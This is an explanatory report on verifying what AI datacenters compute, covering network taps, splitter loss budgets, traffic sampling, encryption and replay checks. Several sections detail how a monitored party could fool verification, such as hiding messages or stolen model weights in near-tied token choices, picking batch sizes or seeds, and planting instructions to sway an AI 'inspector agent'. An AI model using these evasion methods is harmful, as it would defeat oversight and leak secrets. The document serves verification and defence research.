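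Classified networks offer a precedent for handling hardware that might have been sabotaged. The German company Infodas makes a network card, also based on an FPGA, that is approved for German, EU and NATO information classified as secret. The chip is configured at a secure facility after manufacture, so a saboteur in the factory can't know what circuit it will contain.

Cankaya argues from such cases that mutually distrustful parties already use this kind of equipment. The cases show that the hardware is fast and reliable enough. But a stock exchange owns its recorders, and traders must accept them to trade there. A classified network also has a single owner. Neither case involves two rival states that must each rule out tampering by the other. Earlier active wardens, some of which handled 100 Gb/s, also relied on one trusted operator. The splitters and the coin flip are meant to remove the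 need for a trusted operator, but nobody has yet tested them under attack.

### What existed by late 2026

The Secure Gateway Device has not yet been built. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python, and the simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly a twentieth of what one pod would need. They expect a small team could build a demonstration within a few months using one serving machine, one FPGA-based device and one machine for checking the results. They also expect the parts to cost less than the engineers' time.

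Others have built simpler recorders. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean (2025) and Amodo Design (2026) built prototypes with physical network taps. In Amodo's published measurements of the hashing device that would sit behind a tap, a server with a 32-core processor kept up with a link of nearly 400 Gb/s when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger. It fell behind at 512 bytes and below, because every packet takes some processing whatever its size. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card reached only about 162 Gb/s.

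If edge traffic carried single tokens, its packets would be about 250 bytes, in the range where Amodo's server fell behind. This doesn't matter for one pod, which uses only a tiny fraction of such a link, but it would matter at the edge of a large site if the links there were full. Amodo concludes that some verification plans will probably need FPGAs or custom chips, but it has not yet built an FPGA version.

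Its results also leave open which hash function to use. The two fastest kinds rely on a secret key, which works well if only the verifier has it. In the Secure Gateway Device, however, the company has to recompute every hash, so it would need the key too, and these functions aren't designed to prevent forgery by someone who has the key. BLAKE3 needs no key but reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets. Amodo considers it a more important question how to define exactly which data to hash so that the company can reproduce it later.

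Researchers have also begun to agree on a complete system. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, gathered about 40 people in Berkeley for a workshop on verification. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that they had mostly agreed on a minimum viable product, with the details still to be announced. The product would combine add-on devices in the prover's datacenter with a separate cluster that checks the recorded work and can send out very little data.

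Most of the engineering for such a system remains to be done. Amodo graded 17 areas of work and found four active, six not started and seven not on track, according to *Fides*, an open-source software version of a packet-hashing tap. Lucid Computing reports that the areas not on track include physical security and ways to assure both sides that a tap is installed correctly.

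## Recording traffic inside the datacenter

The company might get hidden instructions and results past a recorder at the edge, but the work itself has to run on the pod's chips, and much of it would send data over the internal networks. A verifier can tap those networks to look for traces of that work.

Internal taps matter most for training. Cankaya notes in his July 2026 working paper that verifying a run that spans many pods requires either one monitored boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the links inside it.

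### What each link shows

A tap on the storage network shows when a machine loads model weights, reads a dataset or saves a checkpoint. If the company has declared a single model and the tap records a second set of weights entering the pod, the company has to explain the transfer. But the tap can't detect extra use of the declared model, because that model's weights are already in the GPUs' memory.

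A tap on the scale-out network records gradients and intermediate results, which are arrays of numbers called tensors. A sample of these tensors can expose a secret job that depends on the tapped link, even if the job loads nothing from storage.

A tap records the traffic on its own level of the network and any traffic on its way to a higher level, but not traffic that stays on lower levels.

| Position of the tap | What it can record | What it misses |
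|---|---|---|
| Storage links | Weights, datasets, checkpoints and cached results on their way to or from file servers | Work that uses only data already in the machines |
| Links between pods | Gradients and other tensors that pods exchange | Any job that fits inside one pod |
| Links between the two layers of switches in a pod | Most exchanges between distant machines in the pod | Exchanges between machines on the same lower switch |
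| Scale-up links | Exchanges between GPUs in one machine or rack | Work on a single GPU |

Cankaya expects the links between the two layers of switches to be the lowest practical place to record traffic in most datacenters, because the links below them are either copper cables or fibres with almost no light to spare.

### How much light a link can spare

Active devices suit the network edge, but the datacenter's internal networks are too fast and too sensitive to delay for them. An optical splitter adds no delay, and because it only copies light, the verifier can't use it to insert data into a training run. However, it weakens the signal that reaches the receiver.

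Engineers measure such losses in decibels (dB). If a fraction f of the light gets through a part, the loss is

L = −10 × log₁₀(f).

Losses along a link add up, and the link's loss budget is the largest total loss at which it still works reliably. A 90/10 splitter sends 90% of the light to the live link, a loss of 0.46 dB, and 10% to the monitor, a loss of 10 dB.

A common type of 400-gigabit link over single-mode fibre may have a loss budget of only 2.7 dB, depending on its connectors. If such a link is 100 metres long and passes through two patch panels, the frames where technicians join cables, it has four connections that lose about 0.35 dB each. The glass adds 0.04 dB, for a total of 1.44 dB, which leaves 1.26 dB for a tap. In addition to the loss from dividing the light, a good splitter loses up to 0.2 dB, and joining it to the fibre adds another 0.1 dB.

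| Splitter | Total loss on the live link | Left with two patch panels | Left with a direct cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 0.52 dB | 0.74 dB | 1.44 dB |
| 90/10 | 0.76 dB | 0.50 dB | 1.20 dB |
| 70/30 | 1.85 dB | −0.59 dB | 0.11 dB |
| 50/50 | 3.31 dB | −2.05 dB | −1.35 dB |

Cankaya considers 90/10 and 95/5 splitters feasible on single-mode links between pods, but all four results for those splitters fall between 0.5 and 1.5 dB of spare light, the range he classes as marginal. Ordinary monitoring taps divert much more light. According to Mission Critical Magazine, they take 30% or 50% of it and weaken the signal by 1.8 to 4.5 dB.

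Laboratory tests gave much better results than this calculation. Corning, which sells splitters, ran a range of 400-gigabit transceivers through a 50/50 splitter at half their rated distance. Corning's *Optical power strength loss?* reports that every link passed with 4.3 to 9.1 dB to spare. One receiver made no errors with about 0.08 milliwatts of light, less than a third of the 0.26 milliwatts in the specification. Most real parts do better than the standard because it has to cover the weakest transmitter and the least sensitive receiver that a maker may sell. Corning warns that extra connectors and differences between manufacturers would reduce these margins.

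A large datacenter will contain some weak parts. Cankaya cites data that Meta published in 2025 on the lowest power each receiver recorded in a day, for one representative type of transceiver. The first percentile was about 0.45 milliwatts, but the weakest links fell below 0.16 milliwatts. Lasers also weaken with age. He concludes that even the 0.5 dB loss from a 90/10 splitter would measurably raise the number of failures across a whole fleet.

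Short failures matter more in AI clusters than in most datacenters, because thousands of GPUs may have to wait while one link recovers. Meta therefore proposes counting all interruptions per year, including brief ones, instead of counting only replaced parts. An operator could measure the harm a tap does in the same way.

These risks favour the 95/5 splitter, but it leaves the monitor with a weaker signal that is harder to read. With a 90/10 splitter, the monitor receives 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts on each channel of a 400-gigabit link. A sensitive receiver from a 2024 experiment needs about 0.11 milliwatts, so it could read signals from strong transmitters but might narrowly fail on weak ones. With a 95/5 splitter, the monitor receives half as much light and would need avalanche photodiodes, more sensitive detectors that manufacturers already use for long-distance links.

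The next generation of links, at 1.6 terabits per second, sends signals twice as fast on each channel. The best simple receiver that Cankaya found for that speed needs about 0.33 milliwatts, so the monitor would probably have to amplify its copy first. Amplifying the light adds noise, and he isn't sure the signal would stay readable. In July he still listed splitter performance at these speeds as an open question, which Amodo Design was investigating. If splitters don't work, he writes, the field may have to concentrate on the edge alone.

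### Multimode and two-way fibre

Single-mode fibre has a glass core about 9 micrometres wide, so light can take only one path through it. Multimode fibre has a core of about 50 micrometres, and light takes many paths of slightly different lengths, so the pulses blur together over distance. This blurring limits one kind of 400-gigabit multimode link to 100 metres. Operators use multimode fibre for short links inside pods because it works with cheaper lasers.

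Cankaya calculated that a multimode link inside a pod could tolerate only a 95/5 splitter, and only if it had no patch panels on it. That splitter would give the monitor too little light to read, and no suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength that multimode links use. Slower multimode links are easier to tap. Corning tested one at 100 gigabits per second with a 50/50 splitter, and it had at least 4.7 dB to spare over 50 metres.

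The verifier could leave these links untapped, or the operator could replace their transceivers and fibre with single-mode versions. Retrofitting would cost about 1% of the datacenter's price, but ordering single-mode parts from the start would cost only about 0.1%. Data that crosses several links has to pass a tap only once, so tapping one layer of the network is enough. The problem should shrink over time, because faster links are pushing the industry towards single-mode fibre anyway.

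In Google's pods, each fibre carries light of the same wavelength in both directions, and parts called circulators separate the two streams at the ends. The circulators and the optical switches that connect the racks absorb a good deal of light, which leaves little for a splitter. With ordinary transceivers, Google would need twice as many optical switches. The verifier can't easily dismiss this difficulty, because one pod is large enough for a whole frontier training run.

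### Sampling a pod's scale-out traffic

Suppose the company's pod takes part in a declared training run with other pods. Cankaya assumes eight switches for this traffic, each with 64 ports of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s):

8 × 64 × 400 Gb/s = 204,800 Gb/s = 204.8 terabits per second (Tb/s).

In his cost estimate, he counts 256 links leaving the pod, which gives the same total if both directions are included. Recording all the traffic at full load would fill a 28-terabyte hard drive about once a second.

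Cankaya puts a splitter on every link and varies which one the verifier records, because if the verifier recorded only a few fixed links, the company could send its secret traffic over the others. Each splitter sends a copy of the traffic to an optical circuit switch, which redirects light without converting it to electrical signals. The switch connects one randomly chosen link at a time to an FPGA that records the data. The splitters behave the same whether or not anyone is recording, so the company can't tell from its own links which one the verifier has selected.

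A 0.01% sample is about 20 Gb/s, which one FPGA can process. A single fibre may carry 400 Gb/s, so the FPGA would record only about 5% of the time.

If the optical switch picked a new link every minute, a secret job that used just one of the 256 links would have a 21% chance of crossing the selected link at least once in an hour, and a 99.6% chance over a day. These figures assume that the job sends data constantly. A DiLoCo run with 500 ten-second steps between exchanges would communicate only once every 83 minutes. At full speed, the pod could send a set of DeepSeek-R1's gradients in about a tenth of a second. Many very short recordings would catch such an exchange more reliably than a few long ones.

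The estimate may also undercount the fibres. Corning describes a common single-mode transceiver that divides its 400 Gb/s among four fibres in each direction. With this type, 256 links would contain 2,048 fibres, and a recorder connected to one fibre would receive a quarter of the link's data in one direction. Another type sends four wavelengths down a single fibre, which suits the design better. Cankaya prefers links with one fibre per direction and lists splitting data across several fibres as an unsolved problem.

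### Matching a tensor to a declared job

A captured tensor is almost certainly unique to one computation. A gradient depends on the model's weights and the text used at a particular training step. A slice of the results cached while serving a model can depend on tens of thousands of tokens.

Cankaya proposes that the company attach a short header to every transfer so that the verifier can find the right job. The header would give the job's number, the type of tensor, the layer of the model, and the training step or position in the text. The headers would be tiny compared with the tensors. Without them, the verifier would have to search through all the intermediate results of a repeated run.

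Suppose the recorder captures a tensor labelled as the gradient for layer 40 at step 8,000 of job 12. If the company has declared that the pod only serves a model, the label alone contradicts its claim. If job 12 is a declared training run, the verifier can rerun the training from the last declared checkpoint before that step and compare the result with the captured tensor. A company hiding a training run would label its gradients as an innocuous type of data, but the numbers would then not match the results of the work that the label describes.

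The recorder may have to keep the tensors themselves. Storing all the scale-out traffic is impractical for the company too, so it can't retrieve the data behind a hash as it can for edge traffic. It could try to recompute the tensor, but computers often round such calculations slightly differently, and then the hash would no longer match. Cankaya mentions an idea he calls speculative, that the company might reproduce every bit if it recorded enough about the original conditions, such as how many requests the chip was processing together.

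Storing all the sampled tensors from one pod would cost about €1.4 million a year, far more than the sampling equipment. At 20 Gb/s, the sample would fill about eight 28-terabyte drives a day, at €500 each. To avoid this cost, the two sides would have to check and delete the samples quickly, or record much less. The recorder would also hold pieces of the company's training secrets, so it could not leave the site.

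Nobody has yet shown how to use such samples of the data that chips exchange to verify that a whole cluster ran the claimed workload and nothing else. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Recording all the storage traffic

The storage network is slower and busy only in bursts. Traffic in DeepSeek's file system, which Cankaya uses as a guide, peaks at about 40 gigabytes per second and averages about 3. Saving checkpoints need not cause a peak. If a training run saves one every 100 steps, the machines can copy it into their own memory and then send it to storage over the next 100 steps.

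In April he thought that taps could hash and timestamp all of this traffic, and the company would keep the original data until the verifier had checked it. A pod's 128 storage ports could carry 25.6 Tb/s together, but he would install enough processors for only 3 Tb/s, about twice the expected average. Several pods would share the processors. The company would have to avoid filling all the storage links at once, and the taps could check that it complied.

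By July, Cankaya was more cautious about clusters that train models. He wrote that checkpoint transfers, like gradient exchanges, would probably require random sampling.

### What the taps cost

The April note gives these estimates for a 256-GPU pod that costs about $12 million.

| Parts | Sampling the links between pods | Recording all storage traffic |
|---|---|---|
| FPGAs | $5,000 | $15,000–$30,000 |
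| Optical circuit switch | $10,000–$15,000 | None |
| Receivers | Included in the total | $20,000–$30,000 |
| Total, with small parts | About $25,000 | $35,000–$60,000 |
| Share of the pod's price | 0.2% | 0.3%–0.5% |

The body of the note puts storage taps at 0.3% to 0.5% of the datacenter's cost, but its appendix gives 0.6% to 0.75%. The difference probably depends on whether the network already has suitable single-mode fibre links. The appendix applies its higher figure to a network that has them, but the parts it lists for that case add up to the lower figure. If the operator also has to replace transceivers, at about $40,000 per pod, the total rises to between 0.6% and 0.8%.

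Even the lower figure may be a slight underestimate. It is based on three to six FPGAs for 3 Tb/s of traffic, but the same note's estimate for the edge uses one FPGA per 400 Gb/s. At that rate, the storage taps would need eight.

Cankaya estimates that recording at the edge would cost about 0.01% of the datacenter's price, while scale-out taps deeper inside the network could cost up to 1.5%, mainly because they need new transceivers. Neither figure includes guards, inspections or the storage of captured tensors.

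### Copper links

No passive part can copy the scale-up traffic that runs over copper. At the newest speed of 224 Gb/s per channel, a copper link can weaken the signal by up to 45 dB, leaving about 1/30,000 of its original power, so the receiving chip has to reconstruct the bits with heavy signal processing. A tap would have to do the same and then retransmit the signal.

A circuit added to the switch chip that connects the GPUs could copy a sample of their traffic. The data already exists as clean bits inside the switch, and Cankaya expects that the circuit would take up little space and add no delay. But only the switch's designer can add it, so a verifier would need NVIDIA's cooperation for NVIDIA's racks, and both sides would have to trust a chip that NVIDIA had modified.

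The alternative is a retimer, a repeater that cleans up a signal partway along a cable. Retimers for 224 Gb/s links were due to enter production in the third quarter of 2026. Retimers also reconstruct the bits internally, but standard models have no output for a copy, so their makers would have to add one. Current retimers each add about 60 nanoseconds of delay, which is a lot for a scale-up network, and the faster ones will probably add more.

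Cankaya expects either approach to be costly and to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin. Until then, the verifier has to rely on the edge and storage taps for any job that stays on copper. This gap in coverage grows as manufacturers connect more chips in one rack.

### Encrypted links

A tap on an encrypted link records data that nobody can read without the key. In most systems that encrypt internal traffic, the server's software holds the key for each session. The company can save those keys and supply them, along with the recorded data, when the verifier issues a challenge. By then the session is over, so disclosing its key doesn't expose current traffic.

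Keys sealed in a trusted execution environment are harder to deal with, because neither the company nor the chip's maker can recover a key if the hardware discards it at the end of a session. Without the key, the verifier couldn't match a tensor to a job. It could still count the bytes, which may be enough to show that two pods exchanged far more data than serving requires.

In April 2026, Cankaya believed that most frontier AI computing still ran on unencrypted internal networks. He said the links between AI chips from Google, Amazon, AMD, Cerebras and Groq were not encrypted. NVIDIA was the exception and offered encryption for at least its scale-up and storage networks. The way its Hopper chips protected data slowed transfers, and the B200 lacked part of what a faster method requires. He expected efficient encryption across whole networks to arrive with the Rubin generation at the earliest.

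NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, which encrypt every data path between their chips, have since entered production. Sealed keys are therefore already a concern for the newest NVIDIA systems, although the launch doesn't show how many operators use the encryption for training. Encrypting the scale-up network makes little difference to the verifier for now, because that network runs over copper that nobody can tap yet, but encryption on the storage network would hide which weights a machine loads.

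The simplest solution is to turn off the hardware encryption on tapped links. Customers would then lose the encryption's protection against a dishonest datacenter operator. Cankaya argues that the edge recorder would restore much of this protection, because an operator who sent stolen data out of the building would leave a record. But the recorder would not stop the operator from reading the data on site.

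The two sides could instead run the checking software inside the trusted execution environment, which would make them depend on the chip's maker again. Or an active tap could decrypt the data and re-encrypt it on the way through, but this would add delay and the tap would handle the company's secrets in readable form.

### Order of installation and supply of parts

For a worldwide agreement, Cankaya would begin with taps at the edge. Storage taps would follow, within months if the need were urgent and over about a year otherwise. Scale-out taps would come last and might take several years, because manufacturers would have to increase production of some parts.

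He estimates the number of parts from Epoch AI's figure of about 15 million H100 equivalents in use worldwide, which Epoch expects to reach about 100 million by 2027. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100 chip. The note gives the smaller figure as its starting point, but its totals correspond to 100 million, so the table shows both. The last column lists production and market figures he collected.

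| Part | Per pod | For 15 million chips | For 100 million chips | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitters | 320 | 19 million | 125 million | About 67 million a year for China Mobile alone |
| FPGAs | 4–7 | 230,000–410,000 | 1.6–2.7 million | Uncertain, probably low millions a year |
| Optical circuit switches | 1 | 58,600 | 390,600 | About 10,000 in 2023; over 50,000 a year forecast for 2029 |
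| Replacement transceivers, if every pod needs them | 640 | 37.5 million | 250 million | About 71 million fast models forecast for 2026 |

The table probably overstates demand, because computing power per chip is growing faster than network bandwidth per chip. One new chip may count as several H100s without needing several times as many links.

Splitters are unlikely to cause a delay, but optical circuit switches could, because equipping even the smaller number of chips would take more than a year's production at the rate forecast for 2029. Transceivers are a problem because datacenter builders already compete for them. For large orders, custom chips could replace the FPGAs, and another way of selecting light might make the optical switches unnecessary. Cankaya also thinks that low demand, more than any technical limit, has held back production of optical switches. One market research firm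 raised its forecast for optical switch sales by about 40% during 2025.

Work on the taps was still at an early stage in mid-2026. Amodo was building a pilot with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200s and was still designing its taps, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

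## Checking recorded traffic by re-running the work

The recorders at the datacenter's edge give the verifier a long list of hashes, which do not by themselves show what the datacenter computed. To find out, the verifier has to pick some of the hashes, move the data behind them to a secure place, and repeat the computation that supposedly produced that data, a process engineers call replay.

Suppose the company's pod answered a question about tax law on Monday. On Friday the verifier picks the hashes that cover this answer and sends its challenge over a one-way link to an evaluation cluster, a small group of isolated machines inside the company's datacenter. The company supplies the original traffic, an index showing which conversation it belongs to, and the settings needed to repeat the work. The machines hash the traffic and compare the result with Monday's hashes. Then they run the declared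 model on the customer's question, check whether it gives the recorded answer, and screen the conversation for forbidden uses. Cankaya's system overview describes these steps and would release a verdict only if machines belonging to different parties reach the same one. If they find no problem, the verdict can repeat the hashes the verifier asked about.

### How many records to check

The arithmetic of random checks works for any amount of cheating. If a share p of the records is false, meaning that the declared work did not produce them, k independent random picks are all honest with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of picking at least one false record is therefore

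P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks when 0.1% of records are false. The chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%.

| Records checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,200 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 27% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

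The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the datacenter. At the request rate Cankaya assumes for a site with 200,000 GPUs, the company's pod would answer about 22 million requests a day. The verifier would need 3,200 checks for the pod and no more than that for the whole site. The chance of catching a false record also grows with repeated checks. A company that falsifies one record in 100,000 has a 97% chance of going undetected after one day of 3,200 checks, but only a 38% chance after a month of daily checks.

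The formula assumes that the verifier chooses records at random, independently of where the cheating is. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) requires the selection to be private and impossible to manipulate, because a cheat who can predict it will use the traffic that nobody checks. Hash commitments help because the verifier can choose after the company has committed to every record. The company must also not be able to avoid a check by saying that the selected record was lost.

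If replay identifies only half of the false records it checks, the chance of detection in the example falls from 96% to about 80%. Rare violations are also hard to find. A single forbidden request among the pod's 22 million has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being selected that day.

### Why the same model gives different outputs

A served model chooses each token partly at random, but a formula generates its random numbers from a starting value called the seed. A verifier who knows the seed can generate the same numbers. The remaining differences between the original run and the re-run come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

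How GPUs split long sums into parts depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when it received the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off.

Most rounding differences don't change the answer, because the chosen token usually leads by a wide margin. But if two tokens nearly tie, rounding can change which one is chosen, and one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. The verifier therefore feeds the recorded answer into the model instead of generating a new one, and checks at each position which token the model would have chosen next. The GPU can process all positions at once this way, which makes checking about three to five times faster than generating.

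If a verifier accepts either word when two nearly tie, the company can hide data in the choice between them. Suppose "tax" and "duty" nearly tie at some point in the answer. The company can send "tax" to mean 0 and "duty" to mean 1, and either word will pass as a rounding difference. A program outside the building with the same model and seed can find the near-ties and read the message.

### How much data the answers can hide

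Karvonen and colleagues tested replay on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each configuration. When the seed was known, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could also detect a provider secretly serving a version of the model that was cheaper to run because its weights were rounded to four bits. Only 300 tokens were needed to distinguish this version from the real one almost perfectly.

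Smaller changes were harder to detect, especially when the researchers accepted results from two generations of GPU as honest. Accepting more variation makes cheating easier to hide, and for the largest model, the method could no longer reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness setting. Using the same type of GPU for the original work and the check solved the problem.

Rinberg and colleagues studied a hijacked server that smuggles out its model's weights in ordinary answers. They checked whether rounding could explain each token and how highly the model ranked it. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, tokens that passed could carry less than 0.5% of the information that unrestricted tokens could, which would slow the theft at least 200-fold. The model chooses from 151,936 tokens, so an unrestricted token can carry about 17 bits, compared with roughly 0.1 bits for a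 token that passes.

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. If false alarms occurred independently across tokens, 95% of honest 300-token answers would contain at least one at a rate of 1%, and 3% would at a rate of 0.01%.

Cankaya and colleagues apply the 0.1-bit figure to a large site:

200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second.

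At that rate, someone could send a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. A 256-GPU pod's share would be about 51,000 bits per second, well above the few thousand that MIRI's shielding is meant to let through.

The 40 million figure is a worst case, which assumes that every GPU serves at full speed around the clock and that the company hides as much as the check allows in every answer. Rinberg and colleagues obtained their limit by counting every token the check would accept, and they expect real attacks to hide much less. However, they assumed an attacker who had broken into an honest owner's server. In a treaty, the prover owns the servers and knows the seeds, so it could plausibly control all the answers.

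The 0.1-bit figure also depends on how the verifier uses the check. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, built an alarm that went off at the first token in the check's most suspicious class. It missed every attack by a sender who didn't know the seed, including one that carried 0.12 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B. It also went off on nearly every honest stream of 250 answers. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so these results count against this particular alarm. They suggest that a verifier also has to track how often mildly suspicious tokens occur.

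Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose an alternative that looks for mismatches where the leading tokens were not close and adds up the evidence over many answers. It caught every attack by a sender without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms in the test. A sender who knows the seed can use only the closest ties. The table shows the results for the fastest such attack tested on each model.

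| Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 answers | Honest tokens that fail to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% | 0.40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% | 0.55% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% | 1.75% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% | 1.65% |

The attack was hardest to detect on the two models with the most honest mismatches. At 0.03 bits per token, the 200,000-GPU site could still leak about 12 million bits per second. A real verifier could check many more than 250 answers and set the alarm level using more than the 125 honest answers in this test, so it might detect some of the attacks that went undetected here.

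### Making replay exact

If rounding differences were removed, the company could no longer blame them for words it chose deliberately. One way to remove them is to rewrite the GPU's basic programs, called kernels, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this in 2025. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek published such kernels for its V4 model in April 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed. That makes exact replay more plausible for a large commercial service.

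Operators may not need special kernels if they keep sufficiently detailed records. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that common serving software already repeats its results exactly under the same conditions, provided it avoids operations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. The operator would have to record the GPU type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was divided among chips, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes during serving, and it is a single number per step.

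Rounding errors could then help reveal an undeclared request slipped into a batch, because the larger batch could leave different errors in the declared answers. Most of these errors would not change a word, so the company would also have to record a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values. Karvonen and colleagues found that fingerprints covering two tokens were enough to detect four-bit weights. The tokens would still have to be checked, because a company could write any text it liked and then compute matching fingerprints.

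The evaluation cluster could use the same type of GPU as the pod or imitate it in software. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates several NVIDIA GPUs, but it is a proof of concept that he has not optimised for speed. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes how ordinary CPUs can exactly reproduce the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA's chips, as long as the checker knows which GPU did the work. *Verde* (2025) instead offers a library that makes different GPUs add in the same order, but the company would have to use it for its own work.

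Even exact replay might leave a smaller channel for hidden messages. The company could process an answer at several batch sizes and send the version whose words carried its message. The replay would still match, because the company had recorded the batch size it used. Kernels that give the same result at every batch size would prevent this. The company could also try several seeds and choose among the answers, so the two sides would have to generate seeds jointly, for example with the coin-flip protocol that supplies the edge recorder's random numbers.

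Cankaya and colleagues also suggest that the edge recorder could add enough noise to the model's scores to outweigh rounding differences. The pod would send the recorder the scores of about 50 top-scoring tokens, and the recorder would return the chosen token. They estimate that this would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds.

### Replaying a training run

There is less evidence that exact replay works for training than for serving. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a record-and-replay method by Chen and colleagues that exactly reproduced seven deep-learning models, one of them commercial. It adds that results generally aren't guaranteed to match across GPU generations or software versions, and that the cost of retraining is a particular obstacle for large language models. Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1 on fully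 deterministic infrastructure. This suggests that frontier training can be deterministic on a company's own chips, but replay by an outsider would be a much harder test.

Small differences also matter more when checking training than when checking an answer. To check an answer, the verifier feeds in the recorded text at each position, so a mismatch at one position doesn't affect the next. In training, a rounding difference changes the weights and carries over into every later step. The verifier therefore has to start from a saved checkpoint and repeat a short stretch of training.

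Re-running even one training step is a lot of work for a small cluster. About 8,125 B200 GPUs could train Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days. If each step took them ten seconds, a rack of 72 would need about 19 minutes to repeat one at the same efficiency, and 3,200 such checks would take six weeks. The verifier would need a larger evaluation cluster or have to run fewer checks.

### Whose machines run the check

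Replay puts the company's weights and its customers' text on the machines that do the checking. If the company controlled all the machines, the verifier couldn't trust the verdict, and if the verifier controlled them, it could try to steal the weights. Cankaya therefore proposes at least three small clusters inside the datacenter, each isolated from outside networks. The company trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. Optical splitters send the same data to every cluster, and a verdict leaves only if their outputs match.

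The company would have to corrupt the other two clusters at the same time to get a false clean verdict. That is difficult only if the clusters have different weaknesses, so they need separately sourced hardware and as little shared software as possible. Blocking an unfavourable verdict is easier, because the company only needs its own cluster to disagree. The clusters would then release nothing, but the disagreement would trigger an investigation.

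Each party also needs fast GPUs, and a government may not trust any that it can buy. Cankaya proposes using a small, simple computer to control them. This computer gives the GPUs the input but withholds the result the company claimed, so a sabotaged GPU can't fake a match without doing the work. The faster method of feeding in the recorded answer conflicts with this because it shows the GPUs the claimed output. The computer could still withhold the fingerprint of the model's internal values and compare it with what the GPUs produce.

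Leaks are more dangerous here than in the pod, because the verifier's machines handle the company's most valuable secrets. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter. A sabotaged machine could leak one bit by deliberately causing a disagreement, so the two sides would have to limit how many unexplained disagreements they tolerate. The installation might fit in three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole datacenter. Still, each additional installation is another place where secrets could escape. Sharing one among several sites would reduce that risk, but sensitive data would then have to travel between buildings.

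Arms-control researchers have built systems on the same principle. One of them, CIVET, uses simple hardware to analyse radiation readings from nuclear warheads and gives inspectors only a go or no-go result. An evaluation cluster's task is harder because it must run large AI models and accept new software whenever the rules change.

A matching replay shows that the declared model produced the answer, but the customer may still have used the model for something forbidden. Cankaya expects the clusters to run AI "inspector agents" that read the text and judge its purpose. The company could plant instructions in a conversation to make the inspector approve it, and Cankaya lists resistance to such attacks as an open problem.

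### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the company could keep its data on its own machines. The company proves mathematically that its committed weights produce the stated output from the stated input. The verifier can check the proof without learning the weights, though in most current systems it learns the model's architecture.

Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system designed for language models, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. zkLLM's developers reported a proving time of 803 seconds for Llama 2 13B.

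Karvonen and colleagues take the 803 seconds to be the time needed to prove one token, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, but Cankaya takes it to be the time needed to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens. If he is right, proofs are already practical for random samples, because checking a finished answer takes only one pass.

On Cankaya's reading, one GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day, so 3,200 daily proofs would occupy 30 GPUs. That is 0.015% of a 200,000-GPU site but 12% of the company's pod. For a model 100 times larger, he expects each proof to take ten times as much GPU time, based on how zkLLM's computing needs grew across much smaller models. The proofs would then need 300 GPUs, more than the pod has.

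Current proofs also don't reproduce the GPU's calculation exactly, because they use whole numbers while GPUs round fractions. The results can still differ when tokens nearly tie. Until someone finds a way to reproduce the GPU's rounding inside a proof, the company could keep hiding data in near-ties.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a much faster method, which commits to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals selected parts. These include some of the model's weights, so a company would not want to send them to a rival. Work on full zero-knowledge proofs continues. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by model layer, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses training.

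### Telling a fault from a violation

Cankaya's scheme counts missing data as a failed challenge, so the company would need backups. A replay that gives the wrong answer is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the company ran undeclared work, that it recorded the wrong batch size, or that a chip made an error.

Software bugs can also look like cheating. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens. Replaying the work with the intended software could have flagged many of the resulting answers.

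Investigators could first repeat the replay on all three clusters. If only one cluster gives a different result, the fault is probably in that cluster. If all three agree but don't match the record, investigators could run the exact software the company used at the time. A bug should then produce the same wrong answer, whereas a random chip error should not.
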